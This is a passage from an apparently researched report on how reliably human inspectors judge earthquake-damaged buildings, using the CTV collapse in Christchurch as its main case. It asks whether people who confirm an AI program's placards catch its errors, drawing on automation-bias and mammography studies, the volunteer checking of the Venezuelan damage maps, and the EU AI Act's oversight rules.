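The officers did not note on their form that they had no engineer with them or that a follow-up was needed. The form listed the assessors as "3 CCC senior officials" (from Christchurch City Council). Within an hour, the station's manager emailed staff that "3 engineers" had found the building in good condition. One officer later explained that a yellow placard would have closed the building until an engineer came, and that they had no reason to think it unsafe. The Royal Commission concluded that the officers should not have confirmed the green placard, but that an engineer might have done the same.

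David Coatsworth, an engineer with 40 years' experience, inspected the building on 29 September. He spent about four hours there and took 109 photographs. He looked at every column on each floor and at about 70 of the 120 joints between beams and columns. Most of the cracks he found in the main concrete walls were less than 0.2 millimetres wide, and the widest were 0.35 millimetres. After consulting colleagues and outside specialists, he reported minor structural damage but no evidence of structural failure. He returned after an aftershock on 19 October and told the building manager that the building was still structurally sound.

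Coatsworth had recommended two further checks, but neither happened. One was to remove the lining from a ground-floor wall and examine the concrete wall behind it, which helped the building resist sideways shaking. The other was to look more closely at a block wall on the west side. Removing the lining would have meant moving the television station's equipment, and the manager did not think it was urgent. Coatsworth had also asked for the structural drawings, but the earthquake had left the council's files in disarray. The manager saw the drawings in October, after the report was finished, and did not pass them on.

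On 26 December, a shallow aftershock struck almost directly under the city centre. The next day, council staff and a rescue team each checked the building from outside, and the council gave it another green placard. The manager rang Coatsworth's firm, found it closed for the holidays and did not arrange another inspection. On 5 January, a tenant asked the council to inspect a cracked column on the top floor, but she withdrew the request after speaking to the manager. They later disagreed about whether he had told her that an engineer had been there since the aftershock, and the commission could not establish what he said.

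In February 2011, two contractors examined the cracks to price repairs, and one dated his quote 22 February. At 12:51 that afternoon, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck close to the city. The building collapsed and 115 people died.

### Missed damage and defects of design

Poor inspection was part of the problem. The council sent officers without an engineer, the officers posted a placard they were not qualified to choose, and no engineer reassessed the building after the December aftershock. A photograph taken on 14 February shows potentially significant new damage near the top-floor column. But the commission doubted that an engineer who saw this damage would have recognised how weak the building was. The engineer might have checked the drawings, or might not have been alarmed.

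The commission did not blame Coatsworth. It called his inspection the most thorough it had considered, and thought the building probably had no significant structural damage for him to find. The danger came mainly from the design, because the columns and joints lacked ductility, the ability to deform without losing strength. Such a building can collapse with little warning, whereas a ductile one usually shows damage well before it collapses.

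The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission concluded in its *Summary and recommendations* that the CTV building should never have received a permit as designed. The Department of Building and Housing's *Experts identify critical factors in CTV collapse* (2012) attributed the collapse to intense shaking, brittle columns and an asymmetrical layout of the walls that resist sideways forces. Fenwick and Bradley, in *Collapse of the Canterbury Television (CTV) Building*, found that the collapse most likely began with the columns in the south-west corner. No damage inspection in September, however careful, could have revealed these defects, because inspectors look for damage that an earthquake has already done.

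Some expert witnesses thought the September earthquake had done more damage than anyone saw. Professor John Mander argued that the building's visible and hidden damage warranted a red placard. Professor Priestley pointed out that the steel mesh in a floor could have broken at a crack only 2 millimetres wide, which the floor covering might have hidden. Cracks in columns can also close under the building's weight once the shaking stops. One set of computer analyses found that the floors had probably separated from the main walls if the shaking was as recorded at one measuring station, but not if it was as recorded at another. The commission could not rule out hidden damage.

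The drawings would have helped more than a longer search for cracks. Coatsworth accepted that they would probably have shown him the inadequate connections between the floors and the main walls. Brian Kehoe, a Californian engineer who testified in support of Coatsworth's methods, agreed that the drawings would also have corrected a mistaken assumption about the joints, though he thought Coatsworth might still have reached the same opinion. The commission decided that a damage inspection should not be the only basis for long-term use of a building like this one. It recommended sorting buildings by age and type of structure, so that the checks needed before people moved back in would not depend on visible damage alone.

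The same problem arose at the Pyne Gould building, where 18 people died in February. Claims Journal's *In New Zealand, Post-Quake Inspections Can Mislead* (2011) reported that inspectors never went inside after the September earthquake and may have spent as little as two minutes at the building. The inspection was poor, but a longer one might have led to the same placard, because the commission found that this building, too, had shown no significant damage before it collapsed.

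### Complaints and appeals in Turkey

In Turkey, residents can challenge the damage class that inspectors give their building. If residents of each province appealed against about a third of the damage reports after the 1999 Marmara earthquake, officials changed between 14 and 29 per cent of all reports on appeal, depending on the province.

That is a high rate of revision, but it does not show how many dangerous buildings inspectors had cleared. The figures combine appeals from families who think the class is too mild with appeals from families who cannot go home because it is so severe. When the two inspectors disagree, the second may also be the one who is wrong.

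After the February 2023 earthquakes, residents again complained that inspectors had recorded damaged homes as undamaged. Such a complaint is only an allegation until someone re-inspects the building, and even a revised class shows only that the two inspections differed. Later shocks that month brought down more buildings in Hatay and Malatya. One of these collapses would count as an inspector's mistake only if someone had inspected and cleared the building beforehand. Even then it might not, because Turkish surveyors must ignore design defects and could correctly class a building like CTV as undamaged shortly before it fell.

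### How far inspectors agree

Few researchers have sent several inspectors separately to the same earthquake-damaged building and compared their placards. The evidence from Christchurch is mostly descriptive. The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission's *Roles and Responsibilities* reports that both rapid and detailed evaluations varied in quality. On the hills south of the city, ground specialists had to reassess properties that structural engineers had given green placards without noticing the danger from nearby cliffs.

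Inspectors erred in both directions. Some witnesses thought that the poorer rapid assessments were generally too cautious. For buildings of unreinforced masonry (brick or stone without steel), the commission found that assessments were not cautious enough. In February, 42 people died when individual buildings other than CTV and Pyne Gould failed, and nearly all of those buildings were masonry or block. The commission also cites research that found moderate damage harder to assess than severe damage or almost none, so inspectors are probably least reliable in the cases where a family most needs an answer.

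Rapid evaluations are also difficult to compare with detailed ones, because the two may not record the same thing. *Can damage observations from the 2019 Le Teil (France) earthquake challenge ESHM20* (2024) used inspection records for 327 buildings in southern France. The inspectors' colour tags showed whether people could use a building, so the researchers had to write their own rules to convert the inspectors' observations into grades of structural damage. A mismatch between a tag and a grade would not necessarily mean either was wrong.

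An inspector's agreement with an earlier rating can also be misleading. Some engineers in Christchurch who were supposed to carry out a detailed evaluation effectively repeated the rapid one, without looking for drawings or working out how the structure carried its loads. Owners then mistook the result for a detailed evaluation because a chartered engineer had signed it. If such a report matched the green placard, it added little evidence that the building was safe.

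There are better figures for bridge inspectors. In a 2001 study for the US Federal Highway Administration, 49 inspectors from 25 states rated the condition of bridge components on the American scale of 0 to 9, using a set of test bridges. Each component received four or five different ratings, according to UTRC, a transport research centre. The study predicted that 68 per cent of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95 per cent within two. If the ratings follow a bell curve, two inspectors chosen at random would differ by two points or more in over a quarter of cases.

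These inspectors had the same information, instructions and tools, and did not have to worry about aftershocks. Their results still seemed to vary with their eyesight, the light and their fear of traffic. Even in closer inspections, they were unlikely to detect local defects such as cracks.

The bridge figures do not transfer directly to placards. Inspectors choose among only three colours, and most people would agree about a collapsed building, so overall agreement may be higher than for bridges, though it could be lower for a block with a few cracked columns. UTRC doubted that the figures applied even to New York State, which it considered to have a robust bridge inspection programme. To measure how reliable its own inspectors are, a city would have to send pairs of them to the same buildings without letting either see the other's result.

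### Why inspectors make mistakes

The main pressure is a shortage of qualified people. After a large earthquake, the first safety checks generally take hundreds of assessors many weeks, according to Macabuag, Altheim and colleagues (2023). In September 2010, about 250 volunteers, including about 75 engineers, carried out rapid assessments in Christchurch. The council had only enough engineers for 29 teams in the city centre. Inspectors evaluated 1,236 commercial buildings and 6,686 homes, most of them within a week, or roughly a thousand a day. At that pace, many inspections could only be short visits, typically to the outside of the building.

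Few of the volunteer engineers had training in inspecting damaged buildings. They received a briefing of about half an hour, which some missed, and had no field manual to take with them. Many were used to designing new buildings, which requires different skills from judging how an old, damaged one will behave. The Royal Commission recommended training, and thought some inspectors needed regular refresher courses.

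Legal protection makes more inspectors available, but it may make them less careful. New Zealand protects inspectors from most legal claims during a declared state of emergency, but the council did not declare one after the December aftershock. Some engineers withdrew because they feared liability, and others were away on holiday. The commission supported wider protection, though it recognised that engineers without it might either refuse to help or inspect more thoroughly.

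Fatigue probably matters too, although its effect is harder to isolate. Many council employees were coping with damage to their own homes and lives while aftershocks continued. After the February earthquake, inspection managers worked to a formal roster intended to keep them alert. Poor records also caused errors. The manager who sent the three officers to the CTV building said he would not have done so if he had known it needed the more thorough kind of rapid assessment, which required an engineer.

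Occupants read more into a placard than the inspector had meant. The language school's newsletter told readers that engineers had inspected the CTV building and found it safe to enter. The building manager knew the green placard had limits but still relied on it. Coatsworth avoided the word "safe" because he found it too imprecise. But he accepted that by calling the building structurally sound and not advising anyone to leave, he had in effect told people they could stay.

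A reassuring placard can also make the next inspection less likely. The advice to get an engineer was not legally binding, so people could have kept using the CTV building without getting one. Elsewhere in the city, owners and their engineers put up their own notices next to the official ones, and the ink on the official placards faded until green and yellow looked almost the same.

In 2014, New Zealand replaced the green placard with a white one (*Post Disaster Building Management Guidance Release*, 2014). Supporters hoped that white would look less like permission to stop checking. The *Rapid building assessment field guide* (2024) from MBIE, the ministry responsible for building rules, has since added new placards and a form to authorise assessors. A new colour may reduce misunderstanding, but residents still have to decide whether to go inside, and many will treat any notice that lets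 them in as a promise that the building is safe.

### Consequences for confirmation and for training data

Inspectors can confirm a placard that is wrong. Suppose a program wrongly clears 1,000 dangerous buildings and inspectors visit all of them. If the inspectors catch nine in ten, 100 keep a green placard. But if 300 of the 1,000 have design defects and no visible damage, the inspectors can catch only nine in ten of the other 700, and 370 dangerous buildings keep a green placard. Sending more inspectors of the same kind would barely reduce that number, but checking the buildings' drawings might.

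Confirmation can also introduce errors. If a program correctly proposes red and a hurried inspector changes it to green, the building's occupants are less safe than they would have been without the inspector. Whether a confirmation requirement helps overall depends on how many of the program's mistakes inspectors correct and how many of its correct ratings they overturn.

The same human errors make programs harder to test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 buildings are dangerous. Inspectors recognise 80 of them and also mark 45 safe buildings as dangerous, for a total of 125. A perfect program would flag all 100 dangerous buildings, but only 80 of the inspectors' 125. Measured against the inspectors' judgements, its sensitivity would be 64 per cent, while a program that copied all the inspectors' mistakes would score 100 per cent. The 20 dangerous buildings that only the perfect program found would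 count as false alarms.

Errors in training data do less harm when they vary from one inspector to another. If one inspector is too strict and another too lenient about similar buildings, a program that learns from thousands of their labels may average out the differences and become more consistent than either inspector. It cannot average out a mistake that nearly all inspectors make. If they give green placards to brittle concrete buildings because these show no cracks, the program will learn to do the same. An inspector with the same training would then probably confirm the program's verdict, and the agreement would look like independent support even though both had made the same mistake.

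The Christchurch case gives little reason to remove the inspector, although proponents of automation can fairly say that a program should not have to meet a standard that people fail to meet. A program that saw only the outside of the CTV building would have had less evidence than Coatsworth, who did not recognise the danger. The Royal Commission considered replacing inspection teams with satellite images, laser scans and sensors, but found these methods generally less accurate for single buildings. Some have improved greatly since then, but none can show the steel inside a joint from a picture of the façade.

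### What an inspector can do on site

The greatest advantage of an inspector on site is the freedom to look for more evidence. Coatsworth lifted ceiling tiles to see the joints above them and checked whether a block wall had struck the columns beside it. When he saw daylight between a wall and a column, he worked out that the flexible sealant had fallen out. In a photograph, the gap could easily have looked like a structural crack. Some parts of a building can be reached only by going there. One of the contractors had the lifts stopped and found vertical cracks inside the shaft that Coatsworth had not seen, though they did not worry him.

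An inspector can also measure cracks. Three people who worked on the fourth level of the CTV building remembered the width of the same crack as about 1, 10 and 50 millimetres. They were not inspectors and were speaking from memory, but a gauge would have given the actual width. An inspector who records the width and measures again after an aftershock can tell whether the crack has grown. Coatsworth did this in October and found that two cracks might have widened slightly.

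Occupants know things that no single visit can reveal. In the CTV building, they had noticed pens rolling off a reception desk, cracks growing past the tape placed on them, and more shaking from traffic than before. Mander thought this extra movement should have warned engineers of hidden damage. Coatsworth replied that people become much more sensitive to movement after an earthquake, which makes such reports hard to assess. Both points are reasonable. An inspector on site can at least ask when the movement began, look at the floor, and request the drawings if the answers are worrying.

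Finally, an inspector can recognise that a building is beyond their competence and call for someone else. The three council officers recognised this on 7 September and told everyone they met in the building that it needed an engineer, but they still left a green placard on the door.

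## Does a person who must confirm catch the machine's mistakes?

In the Turkish example, a program with 99 per cent sensitivity cleared 1,058 dangerous buildings. The number that a confirming inspector would catch depends on how well inspectors judge those particular buildings.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose a building stays closed if either the program or the inspector raises the alarm. A dangerous building then gets a green placard only if both miss it. The share of dangerous buildings that both miss is the joint miss rate:

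joint miss rate = program's miss rate × share of the program's misses that the inspector also misses

The second factor is the inspector's ordinary miss rate if the program and the inspector make unrelated mistakes, and higher if their mistakes have a common cause. The table shows the effect for a program that misses 1 per cent of the Turkish buildings.

| Share of the program's misses that the inspector also misses | Joint miss rate | Dangerous buildings cleared, of 105,794 |
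|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.1% | 106 |
| **30%** | 0.3% | 317 |
| **50%** | 0.5% | 529 |
| **80%** | 0.8% | 846 |
| **100%** | 1% | 1,058 |

An inspector who normally misses one dangerous building in ten may do much worse than the first row shows. Suppose that the photographs don't show the damage in 40 per cent of the dangerous buildings the program missed. An inspector who confirms from the same photographs misses all of these and one in ten of the rest. That is 46 per cent of the buildings the program missed, so 487 dangerous buildings get green placards. If the inspector also sees the program's "safe" label first, looks less carefully and misses half of the buildings with visible damage, the share rises to 70 per cent and 741 dangerous buildings get green placards.

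A less skilled inspector could do better with different evidence. An inspector who visited the buildings and missed 40 per cent of them, for reasons unrelated to the program's errors, would let 423 through.

There are no good measurements of this overlap for building inspection, but there are some for breast screening, where biopsies and years of follow-up eventually reveal many of the cancers that readers missed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a person read mammograms after an AI program had read them. The person missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings, and the program had also missed it in 32 of those 45. That overlap is large, but it isn't enough to calculate the second factor in the formula, which also depends on how many of the program's misses the person caught.

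People and programs have some different weaknesses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either the AI or the human readers had caught, but not both. The median size was 9 millimetres for the cancers that the AI missed and 21 millimetres for those that people missed. The sample left out cancers that both had missed, so it can't show how common those are. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, routine screening of 10,889 women in Aberdeen found 106 cancers, and AI support led to the diagnosis of another 11 that the routine readings had missed.

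### Seeing the program's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with a simulated flying task. Some volunteers had a very reliable monitoring aid. When it failed to report an event, they missed the event more often than volunteers who had no aid. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when their instruments contradicted it. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

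Wrong suggestions can sway radiologists too. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

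| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderate** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer, though, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

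For placards, the more relevant danger is a program that fails to warn. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience as they judged 60 mammograms with and without AI marks. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the AI missed the cancer in 14 of these cases. The readers found a median of 71 per cent of these cancers without the marks and 39 per cent with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers' eyes stopped less often and for less time on these images.

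This result bears on the second factor of the joint miss rate. Readers who had not seen the program's output missed 29 per cent of the cancers that it had missed, and readers who had seen it missed 61 per cent. If inspectors behaved the same way, they would give green placards to about 307 of the 1,058 Turkish buildings without seeing the program's output and to about 645 after seeing it. The 29 per cent figure is encouraging, because those readers caught most of the cancers the program missed while working from the same image. But the study had only ten readers and a small test set, and a mammogram often shows the cancer, whereas a photograph of a façade may not show a cracked column.

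AI marks can also direct attention to the right place. Hall (2025) describes a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without such marks. With the marks, they looked longer at the regions that contained lesions and were about 4 per cent better at ranking cancers above healthy cases, although their sensitivity and specificity did not change. This is compatible with the fall from 71 to 39 per cent in the other eye-tracking study, because that fall concerns only cancers that the program missed, while the average over 150 cases includes many in which the program was right.

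Advice from people can cause the same bias. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. An inspector who sees a colleague's green placard before judging the building may therefore be biased in the same way.

Training people to use AI may not be enough to protect them from its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2026), whose trial Sánchez also reviews, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. One group received correct advice from a language model in all six cases, and the other received advice with clinically significant errors in three of the six. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have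 done even worse.

A person who confirms cases one at a time may also fail to notice that a program is unreliable. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays. It had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88 per cent of its warnings were false. Each clinician had seen only a few of the patients. An inspector who confirmed thirteen green placards a day would have much the same difficulty noticing errors, because a wrongly cleared building usually looks like any other until the next earthquake.

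Long use of a program may weaken the skill needed to check it. When working without AI, 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, since differences in patients or season could also explain the drop. Earthquake inspectors would use a program only once every few years, so they may lose less skill by relying on it, but they may also have less practice to begin with.

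### Dangers that seldom appear

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained a tool, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were slips. Their volunteers answered "no" out of habit and noticed the mistake at once. Letting them correct their last answer nearly eliminated the effect. In later experiments with harder pictures, allowing corrections did not eliminate it. The effect also appears among professionals. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer into the normal work of a screening clinic, where cancer was rare, and radiologists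 missed 30 per cent of them. They missed 12 per cent when they read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer.

A good program makes this problem worse for the person who confirms its "safe" labels. In the Turkish example, 1 building in 7 is dangerous, but only about 1 in 600 of those the program labels "safe" is. An inspector who checked 13 of these a day would come across a dangerous one about every 46 working days. If the program's sensitivity rose to 99.9 per cent, only about 1 in 6,000 buildings labelled "safe" would be dangerous, and an inspector might work through the whole emergency without seeing one. The inspector would then have good reason to expect the next building to be safe, and might demand more evidence before calling it dangerous.

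Experiments on automation bias usually don't test programs that are rarely wrong. The program was wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the Dratsch experiment, and it missed the cancer in 14 of 60 in the British one. Such frequent errors may have made readers more suspicious than they would be at work, and they might have searched less if errors had been rare. The experiments show that people rely too much on a program's verdict, but a city couldn't use their percentages to predict how many incorrect placards its own inspectors would catch.

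### Comparing a pair with its better member

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of more than a hundred experiments to test whether a person and a program do better together than either does alone. On average, the pairs did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) emphasises two further results. Pairs lost performance in tasks that involved making decisions and gained it in tasks that involved creating something. They also lost performance when the program was better than the person, and gained it when the program was not.

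Wilson and colleagues suggest from this that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but that doesn't follow, because the pair is compared with its better member, and that standard rises as the program improves. Suppose a person is right 80 per cent of the time, a program 70 per cent and the two together 83 per cent. The pair is three points better than the person alone. If a new program is right 95 per cent of the time and the pair 90 per cent, the pair is five points worse than the program alone, although it is right more often than before. That loss is still a reason to ask what the person contributes.

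We can also learn little from such an average about any particular way of combining a person and a program. Letting a program advise a person who makes the final choice is different from letting either one keep a building closed. Measures of overall performance may also give both kinds of error equal weight. A pair that caught more dangerous buildings but closed many more safe ones could be less accurate than the program alone and still be the better choice for the residents.

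*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways oversight can reduce harm: a person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. The paper treats the third as the most demanding. A confirmation requirement for placards needs only the second, error detection.

### Better results in Swedish mammography

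The strongest evidence that a person and a program can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results for about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. They followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings.

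| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists with AI support found a larger share of the cancers, and this difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent.

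The way the radiologists worked may explain part of this success. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10. The program could not clear anyone by itself, because at least one radiologist looked at every examination.

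The program could also mark suspicious places on the image for examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists read the image first without these marks and then with them, which gave them a chance to find a cancer before the marks drew their attention elsewhere. However, their first reading was not fully independent because they could already see the risk score.

The trial also used the risk score to assign a second radiologist to the examinations where one was most useful. In earlier studies of the same program, examinations with a score of 10 contained 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers that screening found. If that held in the trial, about 1 woman in 19 in this group had a cancer that screening could find, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 in the rest. Radiologists reading the high-risk list would therefore have seen cancers often, which should have reduced the rare-target effect. The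 same effect could have made them less alert when reading the rest, and only one radiologist read each of those examinations.

Lastly, the instructions made it harder to dismiss the strongest warnings. Radiologists were to recall the 1 per cent of women with the highest scores unless the program had made an obvious mistake. They could take uncertain cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

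The trial tested all of these features together, so it can't show which of them mattered. It also had no group in which the program decided alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added. About one cancer in five was still missed. But the result refutes the general claim that people get worse at finding things when they work with AI.

Other studies suggest more than one arrangement can work. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the program's result, and the program could independently send a case to a joint discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than the usual double reading. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without, with no increase in recalls.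 The German study was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

A building inspector could copy much of the Swedish procedure, but would lack two of its advantages. The radiologists had good, standardized images of the whole breast. They also had an established system for further testing of suspicious cases, while an authority that closes a block after an earthquake may have no engineer free to examine it for weeks.

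### When the program is better than the expert

As programs improve, the person with the final say may be less accurate than the program. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reported that a program correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard simulated cases, and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. If these physicians could overrule the program, many of their changes might make the diagnosis worse.

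People also don't reliably adopt a program's answers when the program is more accurate than they are. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez reviews, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those who could consult GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that physicians had asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

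Whether overrides increase the number of dangerous buildings cleared is a matter of arithmetic. Let s be the program's sensitivity, a the share of its misses that the inspector corrects, and b the share of its correct warnings that the inspector cancels. Overrides reduce the number of dangerous buildings with green placards only if

(1 − s) × a > s × b

With 99 per cent sensitivity, the program correctly flags 104,736 of the dangerous Turkish buildings and misses 1,058. An inspector who corrects half of the misses catches 529 more. But if the same inspector wrongly cancels just 1 per cent of the correct warnings, another 1,047 dangerous buildings get green placards, a net increase of 518 over using the program alone. The inspector would have to cancel fewer than about 1 correct warning in 200 to reduce the number of dangerous buildings with green placards. If the program had 80 per cent sensitivity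 and the inspector still corrected half of the misses, the limit would be 1 in 8.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects of an override. In Britain, two readers judge each mammogram, and at some centres further readers arbitrate any disagreement. The researchers took records from two London centres and replaced the second reader with Google's AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases. After exclusions, the study covered 45,602 women, including 723 with cancer.

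| | Two human readers | One human reader and the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity before arbitration** | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| **Sensitivity after arbitration** | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| **Specificity before arbitration** | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| **Specificity after arbitration** | 96.5% | 96.8% |

These sensitivities are low because the researchers counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including many that the original screening had not found. Replacing a reader with the program raised sensitivity by almost ten percentage points before arbitration, but by only 1.2 points after it.

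The percentages imply that arbitration in the AI group dismissed about 117 cancers and spared about 3,900 healthy women an unnecessary recall, or about 33 false alarms removed for each cancer dismissed. A screening service might accept this exchange, since recalls are frightening and costly and some of the cancers would be found later. But an authority that issues placards could reasonably prefer to keep 33 sound buildings closed until someone has examined them than to clear one dangerous building in which people may die.

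The arbitrators' mistakes were often understandable. They overruled the program on 93 cancers that it had correctly recalled. For 84 of these, Warren and colleagues could compare the program's marks with the cancer's actual position. In 36 cases the program had marked the wrong place, so the evidence the arbitrators rejected was wrong. In 24 it had marked only the cancer, and in most of the others it had marked the cancer and other places too.

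Extra information did not always help either. The arbitrators had earlier mammograms to compare for three-quarters of the 93 women, against half of all arbitrated cases in the AI group. In about two-thirds of the cases with earlier images, readers said the images had affected their decision. An abnormality that has hardly changed in three years may look harmless when it is not, and an engineer comparing a crack with an old photograph could make the same mistake.

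To catch the program's mistakes, the person needs information that the program lacks and that bears on whether the building is dangerous. An inspector's findings on site can correct a program even if it reads photographs much better than any engineer. But the inspector has to apply each finding only to the question it answers. Finding no crack in the basement is not a good reason to cancel a warning about a leaning upper storey. In Microsoft's test, by contrast, the physicians and the program could obtain the same facts about each case, so the physicians had no evidence of their own to add.

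Programs that detect damaged buildings still miss far too many for a careful inspector to be likely to do more harm than good. One leading program found only 22 of 72 destroyed buildings in İslahiye. An inspector who caught half of the 50 it missed would add 25 buildings, more than the 22 that would be lost if the inspector also cancelled every correct warning. The argument against overrides becomes serious only once someone has shown that a program is highly sensitive in the city where it is used. Even then, it applies only to letting inspectors cancel warnings, not to letting them add new ones.

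### Volunteers who checked the Venezuelan maps

After the earthquakes of June 2026, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, a charity that organises volunteer mappers, had volunteers check AI damage maps. They used MapSwipe, an app that displays satellite images. The charity's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response* reports that 600 volunteers contributed in four days. The charity called this a human in the loop. In *Earthquake in Venezuela*, the Disasters Charter, through which space agencies share satellite data, listed a resulting product as "AI generated, Human validated building damages".

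The volunteers judged small areas instead of single buildings, under rules set out in the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Validated damage areas*. Several volunteers saw each area and marked it "damaged" or "not sure". If more than half marked it "damaged", the area became "accepted", meaning confirmed damage. Otherwise it stayed "uncertain". Volunteers had no separate answer for an area that looked undamaged, and the "not sure" count included people who had not marked any damage.

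The volunteers saw only areas that at least one of two AI programs had flagged as damaged. Each record in the data names the source of the flag, and the only possible entries are fAIr, Microsoft or both. *2026 Venezuela earthquake* confirms that the charity merged the flags from these two programs to make the set for validation.

Such a check can remove false positives, but it can't find a building in an area that both programs missed. Nobody showed the volunteers those areas, so in terms of the joint miss rate, they missed everything that both programs missed. More volunteers, or expert engineers in their place, would have missed the same buildings.

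The majority rule could also hide damage that a program had found. Suppose five volunteers look at a damaged area independently. If each has a 70 per cent chance of recognising the damage, the area becomes "accepted" 84 per cent of the time. If the damage is hard to see and each has only a 40 per cent chance, that falls to 32 per cent, and with 15 such volunteers it falls to 21 per cent. A majority is more reliable than one person only if each person is more likely than not to be right. The charity kept the "uncertain" areas in its data, so users could still look at them, but anyone who used only the confirmed areas would miss them.

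The volunteers, like the programs, worked from images taken from above. The charity left out the radar map because people can't easily confirm radar changes by eye. That was sensible for a visual check, but it excluded the only source with a different kind of evidence.

The organisers acknowledged several of these limits in their presentation. They warned that "multiple people can be wrong as well", that conflicting votes were hard to resolve, and that remote checks needed to be combined with field data. The check was still useful for its original purpose. Every false alarm that volunteers remove from a map saves a team a wasted trip, and volunteers can work from anywhere while the inspectors are still travelling.

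The danger is that people will take "human validated" to apply to the whole map. A resident whose street has no mark might think someone had checked it and found no damage, when probably nobody had looked at it.

In a discussion on the OpenStreetMap forum, *Mapping to support the Venezuela earthquake response*, a volunteer compared the published damage maps with a list of towns and villages. Of 109 places on the coast near La Guaira, 42 were outside all the maps that the volunteer tested. New satellite images soon covered many of these, but until someone assessed the images, the volunteers on MapSwipe had nothing from those places to confirm or reject.

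## What do laws and standards require?

Volunteers checked the Venezuelan damage maps at a charity's request, but a public authority that lets a program propose placards would have to follow several sets of rules. Laws on AI mostly require that a person be able to intervene, while building law specifies who may post a placard.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text on oversight as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers (the companies or bodies that develop a system) to design it so people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. One such misuse would be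 a town treating every unmarked building on a damage map as safe.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight that matches the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build a safeguard into the program, such as a block on proposing green without photographs of every side of the building. The provider can also specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

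| Ability of the overseer | Example for a placard program |
|---|---|
| **(a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults** | Knowing that it cannot detect cracked columns under an intact roof |
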